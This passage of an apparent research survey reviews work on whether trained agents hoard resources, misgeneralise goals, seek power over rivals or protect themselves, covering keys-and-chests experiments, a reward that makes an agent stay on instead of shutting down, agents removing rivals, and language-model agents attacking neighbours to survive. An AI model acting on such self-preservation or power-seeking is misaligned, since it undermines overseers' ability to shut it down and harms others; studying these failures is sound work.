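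But a narrow view can also lead an agent to gather more of the supplies it already knows how to get. A player can set out thirsty if it sees the next lake, but otherwise it should drink first. The extra water protects the player in case it doesn't find another lake, though an observer who can see the whole map might call it excessive. A fair test for excess has to compare an agent's supplies with what it needs given what it could know.

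### When looking first is worth a step

Information can also be useful for many goals. Suppose the doors in the two-door world look the same, so the agent doesn't know which leads to L and which to the hub and its three end states. The agent earns 1 point for reaching one particular end state, and it can't come back through a door. It thinks each door is equally likely to lead to that state. Looking through a keyhole takes one step and shows which door is which.

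If the goal is L, guessing gives the agent an even chance of 1 point after one step, which is worth ½γ. Looking first guarantees the point after two steps, which is worth γ². Looking is better when γ is greater than ½. If the goal is A, guessing is worth ½γ² and looking first is worth γ³, so the condition is the same.

When the agent can see which door is which, going to the hub is best for three of the four goals, but when it can't, looking through the keyhole first is best for all four, provided that γ is above ½. Without a keyhole, the agent could only guess, so it would not tend to go to the hub, even though the hub's POWER would be the same.

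If the agent already believes with probability p that one door is right, a look that takes k steps is worthwhile when γᵏ > p. The table shows the largest k that meets this condition.

| Confidence in the better door | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 68 | 692 |
| 90% | 0 | 10 | 105 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

So a patient agent may have good reason to make a long scouting trip. Looking is worth less when it is unreliable. If looking through the keyhole identifies the right door only 80 percent of the time, an agent with no idea which door is right should look only when γ is above 0.625.

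The result also depends on whether the agent can undo a mistake. Suppose its goal is L, and it can walk back from the wrong door by taking two extra steps. Guessing is then worth ½γ + ½γ³, which is never less than γ², the value of looking first, because opening a door also shows the agent whether it chose correctly. But if the wrong door leads to lava and the agent loses 10 points, even an agent that is 99 percent sure should look first. With γ = 0.99, guessing is worth about 0.88 points and looking is worth 0.98. Hidden information therefore encourages caution mainly where mistakes are severe or permanent.

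### What agents with a narrow view learn

The calculation assumes that the agent knows how valuable it is to look. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested what a trained agent does when its field of view shrinks. Their world has two patches of mushrooms separated by a gap. One has morels, which are worth 30 points each but grow back very slowly. The other has oyster mushrooms worth 1 point and poisonous mushrooms worth −1, and both grow back quickly. The best plan is to pick oyster mushrooms most of the time and cross the gap whenever the morels have grown back.

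Agents trained with DQN did almost exactly that when they had the widest views. With a view 7 cells wide, they rarely visited the morels. Views of 3 or 5 cells are too narrow to see across the gap, and agents with these views wandered without seeming to seek reward. None of the agents with narrow views learned to make trips to check whether the morels had grown back.

The morels were equally valuable in every version, so this is good evidence that agents can fail to pursue a rich resource because they can't see it. However, these agents also had no memory, so they couldn't keep track of where the morels were or how long ago they had picked them. The agents in ForageWorld had memory, and they learned to return to food patches that were out of sight.

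Tang and colleagues tested memory in another task where the two patches looked alike but differed in which mushrooms were worth picking, and the values changed every 250,000 steps. PPO with a recurrent network outperformed every other learning agent and nearly matched a search program that knew the location and value of every mushroom. Even adding a running average of recent rewards to the agent's input helped. Memory helped much less in a harder world with four patches, where a signal showed the best patch for only 10 steps in every 100. These results concern reward, so they don't show whether memory led the agents to make checking trips.

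### Two food sources and three kinds of curiosity

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) studies exploration and caution in a world small enough to solve by computer. The agent lives on a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It has at most 30 units of energy, loses one per step, gains 15 by eating, and dies at zero. Each source is sometimes empty, and the agent can tell whether it is empty only by standing on it.

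In between visits, the agent has to rely on its belief. At each step, a full source has a 20 percent chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20 percent chance of refilling. If b is the agent's belief that a source is full, its belief one step later is

0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)

An agent that has just seen food at one source believes there is an 80 percent chance of food there one step later and a 68 percent chance after two. The other source is eight steps away, and by the time the agent reaches it, the estimate for the first source has fallen to about 51 percent, so the earlier observation is almost useless.

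None of the three kinds of agent in the study has an outside task. Each has a different built-in motive:

- The maximum occupancy agent values having a variety of actions throughout its future. It has a reason to eat, because a dead agent can do only one thing.
- The active inference agent avoids running out of energy and prefers places where its observations are reliable.
- The empowerment agent seeks states where its next five actions have the most influence on what it will observe.

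The maximum occupancy agent kept travelling between the sources. The standard active inference agent settled at one source. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but its five-step horizon was too short for the other source to affect its choices. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't test a longer horizon because it would have required much more computation.

The active inference agent has a parameter that controls how random its choices are. The fairest comparison uses a value at which this agent lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent and varied its actions about as much.

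| Behaviour | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The maximum occupancy agent travelled even though it didn't need the food. An agent that stays at one source finds food there about every other step, whereas crossing the grid uses 8 units of energy and ends at a source that is empty about half the time. The active inference agent survived longest when its choices were least random, living for 4,883 steps on average and spending 99.8 percent of its time at one source. With the most random setting tested, it lived for 539 steps.

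The maximum occupancy agent became more careful as its energy fell. Above about 15 units it wandered freely, and below that it headed more directly for food. The active inference agent's choices also became less varied as it ran low, but its caution depended partly on the penalty the researchers set for death. With no penalty, the more random versions valued being nearly dead above being well fed. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the penalty to match the agent's specified preferences, about 1,382, it lived far longer but used much less of the grid. For the main results they chose a penalty of 100, which let the agent both survive and explore.

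Hidden information doesn't always lead to exploration, because an agent that values reliable observations may stay in the one place where it has them. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more widely in richer worlds, where there is more to be uncertain about.

This study is limited as evidence about trained agents because its policies were calculated from a complete description of the world. Even with beliefs rounded to the nearest tenth, there are about 94,000 combinations of position, energy and belief, so the method wouldn't work for Craftax. The study also doesn't include a version where the agent can always see the food, so it can't show how much of the behaviour comes from the food being hidden.

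### Comparing full and partial views fairly

An agent that sees only a small window of the map needs memory, and adding memory changes more than what the agent knows. Comparing it with an agent trained on the whole map therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a narrow view. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to control simulated robots, sometimes hiding the positions or the speeds of the joints. In most of these tasks, agents with memory and partial information did better than agents with full information and no memory, which can't be because they knew more. The results also depended on the type and size of the network and on how many copies of the world ran in parallel.

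Tao and colleagues call a task "memory-improvable" only if agents do better when they receive more information and everything else stays roughly equal. One of their tasks is a version of Craftax that hides the player's inventory. Three kinds of agent with memory did better than one without, but none matched an agent that could see the inventory. An agent that can neither see nor remember its inventory might keep chopping trees because it doesn't know that it has enough wood, and an observer could easily mistake this for hoarding.

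Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, separate the two effects with ten games that each have a fully visible and a partly visible version. They define two quantities:

observability gap = reward with memory and a full view − reward with memory and a partial view

memory bias = reward with memory and a full view − reward without memory and with a full view

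The gap measures how much performance the agent loses by having to work out what it can't see. The bias measures how much memory helps or hurts performance when there is nothing to remember. In these games, unneeded memory always hurt, probably because networks with memory are harder to train.

Two of the seven memory networks tested earned almost the same average reward in the partly visible games, 0.469 and 0.471. The first network's gap was 0.090 smaller, meaning it was better at inferring what it couldn't see, but its bias was 0.091 worse, meaning that having memory hurt its performance more in general. These differences cancelled out, so comparing only rewards would have missed them.

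The same method would work for resource gathering, measuring pieces of wood instead of reward. Suppose an agent with memory collects nine pieces with either view, while an agent without memory collects four with a full view. The difference would then come from the network rather than from what the agent can see. Neither benchmark reports what agents gathered, so this comparison has yet to be made.

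Wang and colleagues also found that even in fully visible games, where only the current screen matters, earlier screens strongly influenced the agents' predictions of reward. A single unusual observation could disturb an agent's choices long afterwards. So if an agent with memory behaves oddly after an experimenter moves it to a world where wood is useless, the cause may be the unfamiliar sights rather than its goals.

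### Do capable agents know their world anyway?

An agent needs some knowledge of how the world changes in order to update its beliefs about things it can't see. In 2025, Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel proved that agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have such knowledge, if they see the full state and don't act at random. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world.

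The theorem assumes a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that, for every goal up to a certain complexity, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is less than ½. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the world's transition probabilities.

Suppose we want to know the probability p that striking a certain rock yields a gem. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

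1. Press button a first, then get a gem from at most k of the next n strikes.
2. Press button b first, then get a gem from more than k of the next n strikes.

An agent that knows p will press the button for the likelier outcome. We repeat the question with different values of k. If p is 0.3 and n is 100, an optimal agent switches from b to a when k is about 30, so our estimate of p is 30/100. For an imperfect agent, the error is at most

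√(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

With δ = 0.1, our estimate is within about 0.074 of the truth for n = 100 and within 0.006 for n = 10,000.

The result holds even when the agent can hardly see anything, because these goals have no deadline. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random and will eventually strike the rock n times. Sight doesn't improve its chances, and only the choice of button requires any knowledge. Cifuentes acknowledges that the agent could achieve such a goal without knowing it had, and that the result might fail if time mattered. The result also depends on defining goals by the true state of the world. If every state looked the same and the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

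The theorem implies that a capable agent that meets its conditions has information about which actions lead where, even if the agent's view is narrow. This matters for power-seeking because the agent could in principle use that information to work out which states keep more goals within reach. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent would prefer those states. In the proof, whoever is questioning the agent sets the goals, and the agent can achieve them by wandering at random, without gathering anything.

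The theorem's conditions also remove much of the reason to seek power. If an agent can get from any state to any other, it can never permanently lose an option, and there is no death or shutdown to avoid. When γ is close to 1, every state in such a world has almost the same POWER, because a bad start hardly affects the agent's long-run reward.

Craftax doesn't meet these conditions, since a dead player can't return to the same game. Its trained agents also fall far short of the required competence. The goal-conditioned agent never obtained an iron pickaxe, and failing at that one goal is enough to miss the requirement, so we can't use the theorem to infer how much the agent knows about iron.

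## Do agents come to value useful things for their own sake?

An agent that knows how its world works could use that knowledge to plan, but it could also gather wood without planning. An agent with a plan chops a tree because it expects the wood to lead to something else, such as a pickaxe. An agent with a habit strikes any tree it finds because doing so earned reward during training. An agent with a learned goal tries to have wood, whether or not the wood leads to anything else.

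These agents may all behave identically on their training maps, but only a learned goal would make a capable agent find new ways to acquire things it has no use for.

### Telling a plan from a habit or a learned goal

Psychologists distinguish plans from habits with a test called outcome devaluation. In the version that *Predictive representations* (2024) describes, a rat first learns an action that earns food. The experimenter then lets it eat its fill, so that food is worth less to it, and checks whether it still takes the action when no food follows. The rat should stop if it was acting for the sake of the food and carry on if it was acting from habit. Heavily trained animals often carry on, according to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023).

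Researchers often associate planning with algorithms that learn a model of the world, and habits with algorithms that don't. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts question this and link habits to repetition instead. Many of the Craftax agents described so far were trained with PPO, which has no explicit world model, but this doesn't mean they learned only habits.

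Devaluation alone can't identify a learned goal, because an agent that wants wood for its own sake and one that collects it out of habit will both keep collecting it. A second test is to block the agent's usual way of getting wood.

| Reason for gathering wood | Wood becomes useless, and the agent can tell | The usual way of getting wood stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Stops | Finds another way if it still needs wood |
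| Habit | Continues | Keeps trying the old way |
| Learned goal | Continues | Finds another way |

The best evidence of a learned goal would therefore be an agent that finds a new way to get wood it can't use. But the agent must be able to tell that the wood is useless. For language-model agents, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes either telling the agent this or setting the reward to zero in a separate phase. An agent in a game would need a visible sign, such as the differently coloured grass in the wood-and-clay example.

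### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment close to this test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents explored mazes containing keys and chests. An agent collected keys by touching them and could then open chests the same way, using up one key per chest. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, but none for collecting keys.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The rules and the reward function were the same in both.

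According to the appendix of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agents were trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. In the test mazes, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

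The paper gives no count of the surplus keys. It shows that the agents earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training, but reward also depends on how many chests a maze allows an agent to open. The direct loss from a detour was small, because with the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, opening a chest 50 steps later reduces its value by about 5 percent.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agents as having learned the simple objective of collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agents may have learned this partly because it is achieved more often than opening chests, while leading to much the same behaviour in training. They compare it to people caring more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected for descendants. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for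 example by changing how often agents came across keys.

They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal. Their formal definition requires that the agent get low reward in the new situation, and that its behaviour be more probable if it is pursuing some reward function than if it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule for responding to what it observes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define "low reward".

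Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on artificial routes through a small grid. Routes that headed for the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of coming from an agent with a goal. The probability was about 7 percent for routes that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorised path. However, the check compared agents only with devices that respond to the type of cell in front of them. It therefore doesn't show that the definition can distinguish a goal of having keys from a more sophisticated habit, such as walking to the nearest key in view.

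The keys-and-chests agents showed signs of both. They could find keys in mazes they had never seen, which takes more than a memorised sequence of moves. But they also chased keys they already had, which looks more like a response to the sight of a key than a desire to own one. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't show that the agents had learned an internal process for optimising an objective.

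### Training agents with surplus keys

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the experiment and tested how much experience with useless keys an agent would need to avoid the failure. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent could see the whole maze and its inventory, so hidden information can't explain its mistakes.

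With standard training, agents kept over-collecting keys unless at least about 10 percent of the training mazes had surplus keys. In CoinRun, the platform game where agents ran past the coin, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of levels was enough to greatly improve the agents' behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a few counterexamples in training may not rule out an agent that fails on them. Suppose an agent can earn a reward between 0 and 1 in each maze, and 1 percent of the training mazes have surplus keys. An agent that earns nothing in these mazes but plays perfectly in the rest has an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training can stop at any agent within 0.01 of the best, it could stop at this one. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

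Their remedy is to train on mazes where the agent has high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. If an agent wastes time on keys, an adversary that picks high-regret mazes will give it more mazes with surplus keys. In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will perform within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the mazes. This guarantee can be weaker if the agent sees only part of its world, as in Craftax.

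Regret-based training usually helped, but one version did worse than standard training at keys and chests. It estimated the best possible reward in a maze from the highest reward an agent had ever earned there. If an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, the estimated maximum is the reward for one chest. An agent that opens one chest then has an estimated regret of zero, so the adversary stops favoring that maze. With the true maximum instead of the estimate, the same method worked well even when surplus keys were very rare in the original mix of mazes.

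The agents' tendency to collect useless keys therefore depended on how often they had encountered useless keys in training. Some apparent over-collecting may also be efficient. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that picking up several keys before opening the first chest can save time later.

### When the reward function confuses means with ends

In keys and chests, the reward function was correct, but the agents learned to pursue something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, looks at agents that maximise their reward function perfectly when that function mistakenly gives some reward for a means. Their example is a world with three states, which we can also describe in terms of keys and chests:

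- While searching for a key, the agent earns 0 points per step and has a small probability ε of finding one.
- While holding a key, it earns −1 point per step and can either keep holding it or open a chest.
- When it opens a chest, it earns M points and has to start searching again.

Suppose a chest is worth 20 points, holding a key costs 1 point per step, and the agent finds a key once in 100 steps. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives 1 point per step for holding a key instead of −1. A cycle then earns 21 points, or about 0.21 per step, but holding the key forever earns 1 per step. The agent therefore never opens the chest, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result in this world.

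The theorem covers reward functions that mix the true reward with a state's value, which measures how much reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, compared with its long-run average. The mixture is

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is the degree of confusion between ends and means. With the numbers above, the agent holds on to the key forever if β is more than about 6 percent. If the chest is worth 200 points and the agent finds a key only once in 1,000 steps, about 0.6 percent is enough. However small β is, the best policy for the mistaken reward function becomes the worst for the true one when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

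Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect similar failures in more complex worlds that meet two conditions, though they leave a general theorem to future work:

1. Some states give high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but they give much less reward than average.

Both conditions matter in the example. If the agent found a new key on every step of searching, a cycle would take three steps and earn 7 points per step by the mistaken measure, so the agent would open chests. If keys crumbled after one step, the agent couldn't keep them.

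Designers may introduce this mistake by rewarding progress to speed up learning. It can also arise when a reward function is learned from people's choices. People who compare two short clips of behaviour often prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, and a common learning method treats that preference as if it were about immediate reward. The paper proves that if each clip shows a single step, this method can learn a reward function that treats value as the reward. It also gives the example of a designer who wants an agent to shut down and rewards it for steps towards doing so. The agent may then stay on to keep taking those steps.

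The theorem doesn't predict that agents trained on the right reward function will come to value useful things for their own sake. The damage also depends on the agent being able to collect the mistaken reward repeatedly, which is impossible in Crafter because it rewards each achievement only once.

### Looking inside trained agents

Researchers can also look for plans and goals inside the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found plans in an agent that had no explicit world model. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable.

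The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the agent's later moves from the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. Another predicted which way the agent would push a box off the square. These probes did much better than probes given only the board. The predictions from the network's activity also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, as we would expect if it was using the time to plan.

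Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's internal activity to make it take a longer route. Edits to the network's last layer worked in 98.8 percent of trials, compared with 27.8 percent for edits in random directions. Edits that made the agent push a box along a longer route worked in 80.6 percent of trials, compared with 4.1 percent for random ones. This is strong evidence that the agent had plans and acted on them. But Sokoban is fully visible and has no randomness, so an agent in Craftax may not learn to plan in the same way.

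*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks for goals in another agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three distances, such as how far away the cheese was, the researchers correctly predicted its choice in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. They conclude that the agent had several goals and that its surroundings affected which one it pursued.

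They also found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location. Changing one of 32,768 activation values often sent the agent to a different part of the maze, although it couldn't send the agent everywhere, and moving the cheese itself worked better. This suggests that researchers could find and edit part of the agent's goal. But the edit may have been more like showing the agent cheese that wasn't there than giving it a different goal.

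A similar attempt was less successful with the Craftax agent that appeared to have reflexes for particular goals. That agent had trained on the standard reward function for a billion steps. The experimenter trained probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used only what the agent could see. Editing the network's activity along the directions the probes found didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

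This failure is only weak evidence that the agent had no internal goal. In Craftax, an agent's surroundings and inventory often make its next step obvious, so a probe for its goal can add little to a prediction of that step. A better test would use situations in which two agents see the same thing but have different goals. The goal might also be stored in a form that linear probes can't read.

The experimenter next tried changing the network's weights. Copies of the agent trained for another 50 million steps on a new reward function, such as one that gave reward only for killing cows, making torches or gathering coal. The experimenter then transferred only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough to make the original agent do as well at the new task as the fully retrained copy.

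Training on different tasks changed different but overlapping sets of weights. The sets for hunting zombies and skeletons overlapped a lot, which makes sense because both tasks require fighting. When the experimenter transferred the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both. But no single set of weights could direct the agent toward any goal the experimenter chose, and each new goal required its own training. The experimenter thought the changes had probably strengthened existing reflexes, although the results were inconclusive. They show that a small change can redirect the agent, but not that the changed weights held a goal beforehand.

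A value network's predictions may be a poor guide to what the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues tested their CoinRun agent in levels where it could walk through the end wall. Its value network predicted the most reward just before the wall, but each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through. The same problem may affect the Crafter study of inventories, which also looked at a value network's predictions.

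### Arguments that give the agent a goal

In their argument about shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent acts optimally for some training-compatible goal. We can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some reward function, since we can always write one that rewards exactly what the agent does. Such a description is useful only if it predicts what the agent will do in situations we haven't seen.

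If we assumed the maze agent's only goal was to reach the cheese, we would often predict its behaviour wrongly. We don't know whether any compact goal would predict the Craftax agent's behaviour well. If that behaviour comes from a collection of reflexes, what the agent does in a new situation depends on which reflexes the situation triggers, and we can't learn this by counting how many possible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

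Turner makes a more general point in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. The world determines which outcomes an AI can reach, but what the AI does also depends on its "psychology", which includes how it turns its goals into plans and anything else that affects how it chooses its actions. Turner says that even the claim that most successful plans for a very ambitious task would be dangerous depends on psychology, because "most" depends on how likely the AI is to come up with each plan.

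One commenter replied that counting possibilities can still give a good first explanation. If we close a door between two equal containers of gas, we can be confident that neither will hold more than 55 percent of the particles, because very few arrangements are that uneven. A mechanism could sort the particles, but we have no reason to expect one. The comparison is weaker for trained agents, because training does sort behaviours, favouring those that earned reward.

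In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024), Turner also argues that agents may come to prefer power for its own sake, in addition to any instrumental reasons for wanting it. The reasoning is that if many tasks involve gaining resources, training will keep strengthening the tendency to gain them. A critic objected that any sensible agent would keep savings or buy a little spare computing power to prepare for unexpected problems. Turner replied, in another commenter's paraphrase, that the agent would be seeking power without any broader plan that required it.

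These views make different predictions when an agent can see that extra resources are useless. The keys and chests environment comes close to this, and agents there kept collecting keys, as Turner's view predicts. But they had trained in mazes where every key was useful, so they may have been acting out of habit. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, the excess collecting largely stopped when about one in ten training mazes had more keys than the agent needed.

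## Do trained agents take resources from others or protect themselves?

An agent that is alone in a maze wastes only its own time when it collects keys it can't use. If other agents shared the maze, the extra keys it takes could leave one of them without a key.

### When scarcity turns options into power over others

Suppose two players each need three pieces of iron. If a cave holds ten pieces, the first player can take three without affecting the second. If it holds only four, taking three leaves too little for the second player, even though the first player's action and reason are the same. Scarcity can also give the first player a reason to block the tunnel or attack its rival, which would be pointless in the richer cave. Power over the other player is then an instrumental goal rather than a side effect of gathering iron.

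Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure one agent's power over another as

the other's expected reward if the agent acts as usual − the other's expected reward if the agent spends one step on its most harmful action

In one example, two players choose X, Y or Z at the same moment. If both choose X, each earns 3 points. But if one switches to Z, both earn nothing, so each player has a power of 3 over the other. A player who chooses Y gets 2 points whatever the other does, so it can escape the other's power by giving up 1 point. Neither player gains by using Z, so an agent can have a lot of power over another but no reason to use it.

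*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, by Stavrianos, examines when one agent's gain in POWER must come at another's expense. It considers constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total. A player's POWER is the best reward it could get, averaged over its possible goals, if everyone else kept to their present strategies. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWERs add up to at least the total reward, and to exactly that total only when each player is already responding as well as possible to the others. If all players are responding this well both before and after a change, one player can gain POWER only if another loses some.

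In chess, for example, a win could be worth 1 and a loss −1, with a draw counted as a win for Black. Two beginners would each have a POWER of about 1, for a sum of about 2, because either could win by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes. For two perfect players, the sum is 0. Better play makes POWER scarcer because it leaves the opponent fewer mistakes to exploit. One commenter found the theorem obvious, but Turner, who supervised the project, had at first expected the sum to stay constant however well the players played.

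The result doesn't extend to every game. According to a follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, POWER isn't scarce in the same way when all players receive the same reward. Most open-ended worlds lie between these extremes. For example, two Crafter players could both find diamonds but might have to compete for the nearest iron.

### Agents that learned to remove their rivals

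Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues tested the effect of scarcity in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In their Gathering game, two agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and each apple grows back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam at the other agent, and two hits remove it from the game for a while. Removing the other agent earns no reward, but it leaves all the apples to the agent that fired.

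The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent hit by the beam stayed out of the game, then trained the agents with DQN for 40 million steps in each version. Agents fired the beam more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. The beam was worth more to them in those versions, so this is good evidence that they learned to use it for its benefits. However, every agent had the same goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents with different goals converge on the same behavior.

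*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes a larger version in which apples can run out. At first the agents found no benefit in tagging each other and quickly stopped. As they got better at harvesting, apples became scarce, and the agents learned to tag rivals to keep them away from the remaining apples. Later they also tagged when apples were more abundant. This may have been mildly excessive, or the agents may have learned to remove rivals before a shortage began. When only one of the twelve agents could tag, it collected more apples than the others and stayed in a smaller part of the map.

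Unexpectedly, excluding rivals also helped preserve the resource. With tagging disabled, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably, presumably because they couldn't stop each other from stripping a patch.

### Hide-and-seek and Neural MMO

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known case of trained agents denying objects to other agents. Teams of hiders and seekers played in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Any agent could lock an object in place, and only that agent's team could unlock it.

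The reward function had no terms for boxes or ramps. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million to learn to climb over the walls with ramps. About 10 million games later, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move. After about 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box they weren't using.

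The hiders learned to lock the ramps as a means to their goal, and doing so was useful only because it limited what the seekers could do. But the reward function made the game constant-sum, so anything that hindered the seekers helped the hiders. The experiment can't show whether agents with unrelated goals, such as gathering food in the same arena, would also lock up tools that others needed.

In *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019), a survival game modelled on online role-playing games, the agents compete only because food is limited. Each agent earns 1 point for every time step it stays alive. It starts with 32 units each of food and water, uses one of each per step, and dies after about 37 steps if it never eats or drinks. Water is unlimited, but a forest tile provides 5 units of food and then takes 40 steps on average to grow back. An agent that only forages therefore needs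 at least eight forest tiles, and 128 such agents need more than a thousand.

Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds with at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents alive at once, then put agents from different worlds together. Those from the more crowded worlds consistently lived longer. On a fixed map, agents also covered more ground when there were more of them, and groups with separate networks settled in different regions. The researchers conclude that agents learned to explore only because others were competing with them. When the map changed from world to world, agents explored well at every population size and the effect of crowding was harder to see. A later paper, *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, also reports more exploration in large populations.

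Competition can change which behaviors are worth learning. In this game, an agent has little need to travel when it is alone but may starve in a crowd if it doesn't. Most agents seem to have responded to scarcity by spreading out, which leaves other agents' options largely intact.

The game also has combat, in which each point of damage transfers a unit of food and a unit of water from the victim to the attacker. When both could fight, agents trained with combat easily beat agents trained only to forage. This is weak evidence that they chose to take resources from others, because the game offered three styles of attack but no option not to attack, and in most of the experiments it also picked the target. An agent could avoid a fight only by keeping its distance.

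### Language models with no instructions to survive

The agents in those games learned from reward inside the game. Language models have already been trained elsewhere, so researchers can put them in a new world without further training. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models this way in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food.

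The agents live on a 30 by 30 grid, and each sees the 5 by 5 area around it. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. Landing on an energy source provides 50 units, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions include these rules but no goal.

The models looked for energy anyway and travelled further than agents moving at random. When the researchers allowed reproduction but not sharing or attacking, a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy, although some first built up much larger reserves.

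Masumori and Ikegami created a conflict by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources anywhere. In a second experiment, they told a single agent to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path led through poison, and they warned that any agent stepping on it would "die soon". The table shows how often agents attacked or shared in the first experiment, and how often they followed the instruction in the second. In the "game" version, the researchers added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game.

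| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" version | Shared | Went for the treasure, poison | Went for the treasure, safe path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% | 100% |
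| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

Five of the eight models never attacked in these trials, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, although Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive. The percentages and their spreads are consistent with only six trials per entry, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8 percent of the time.

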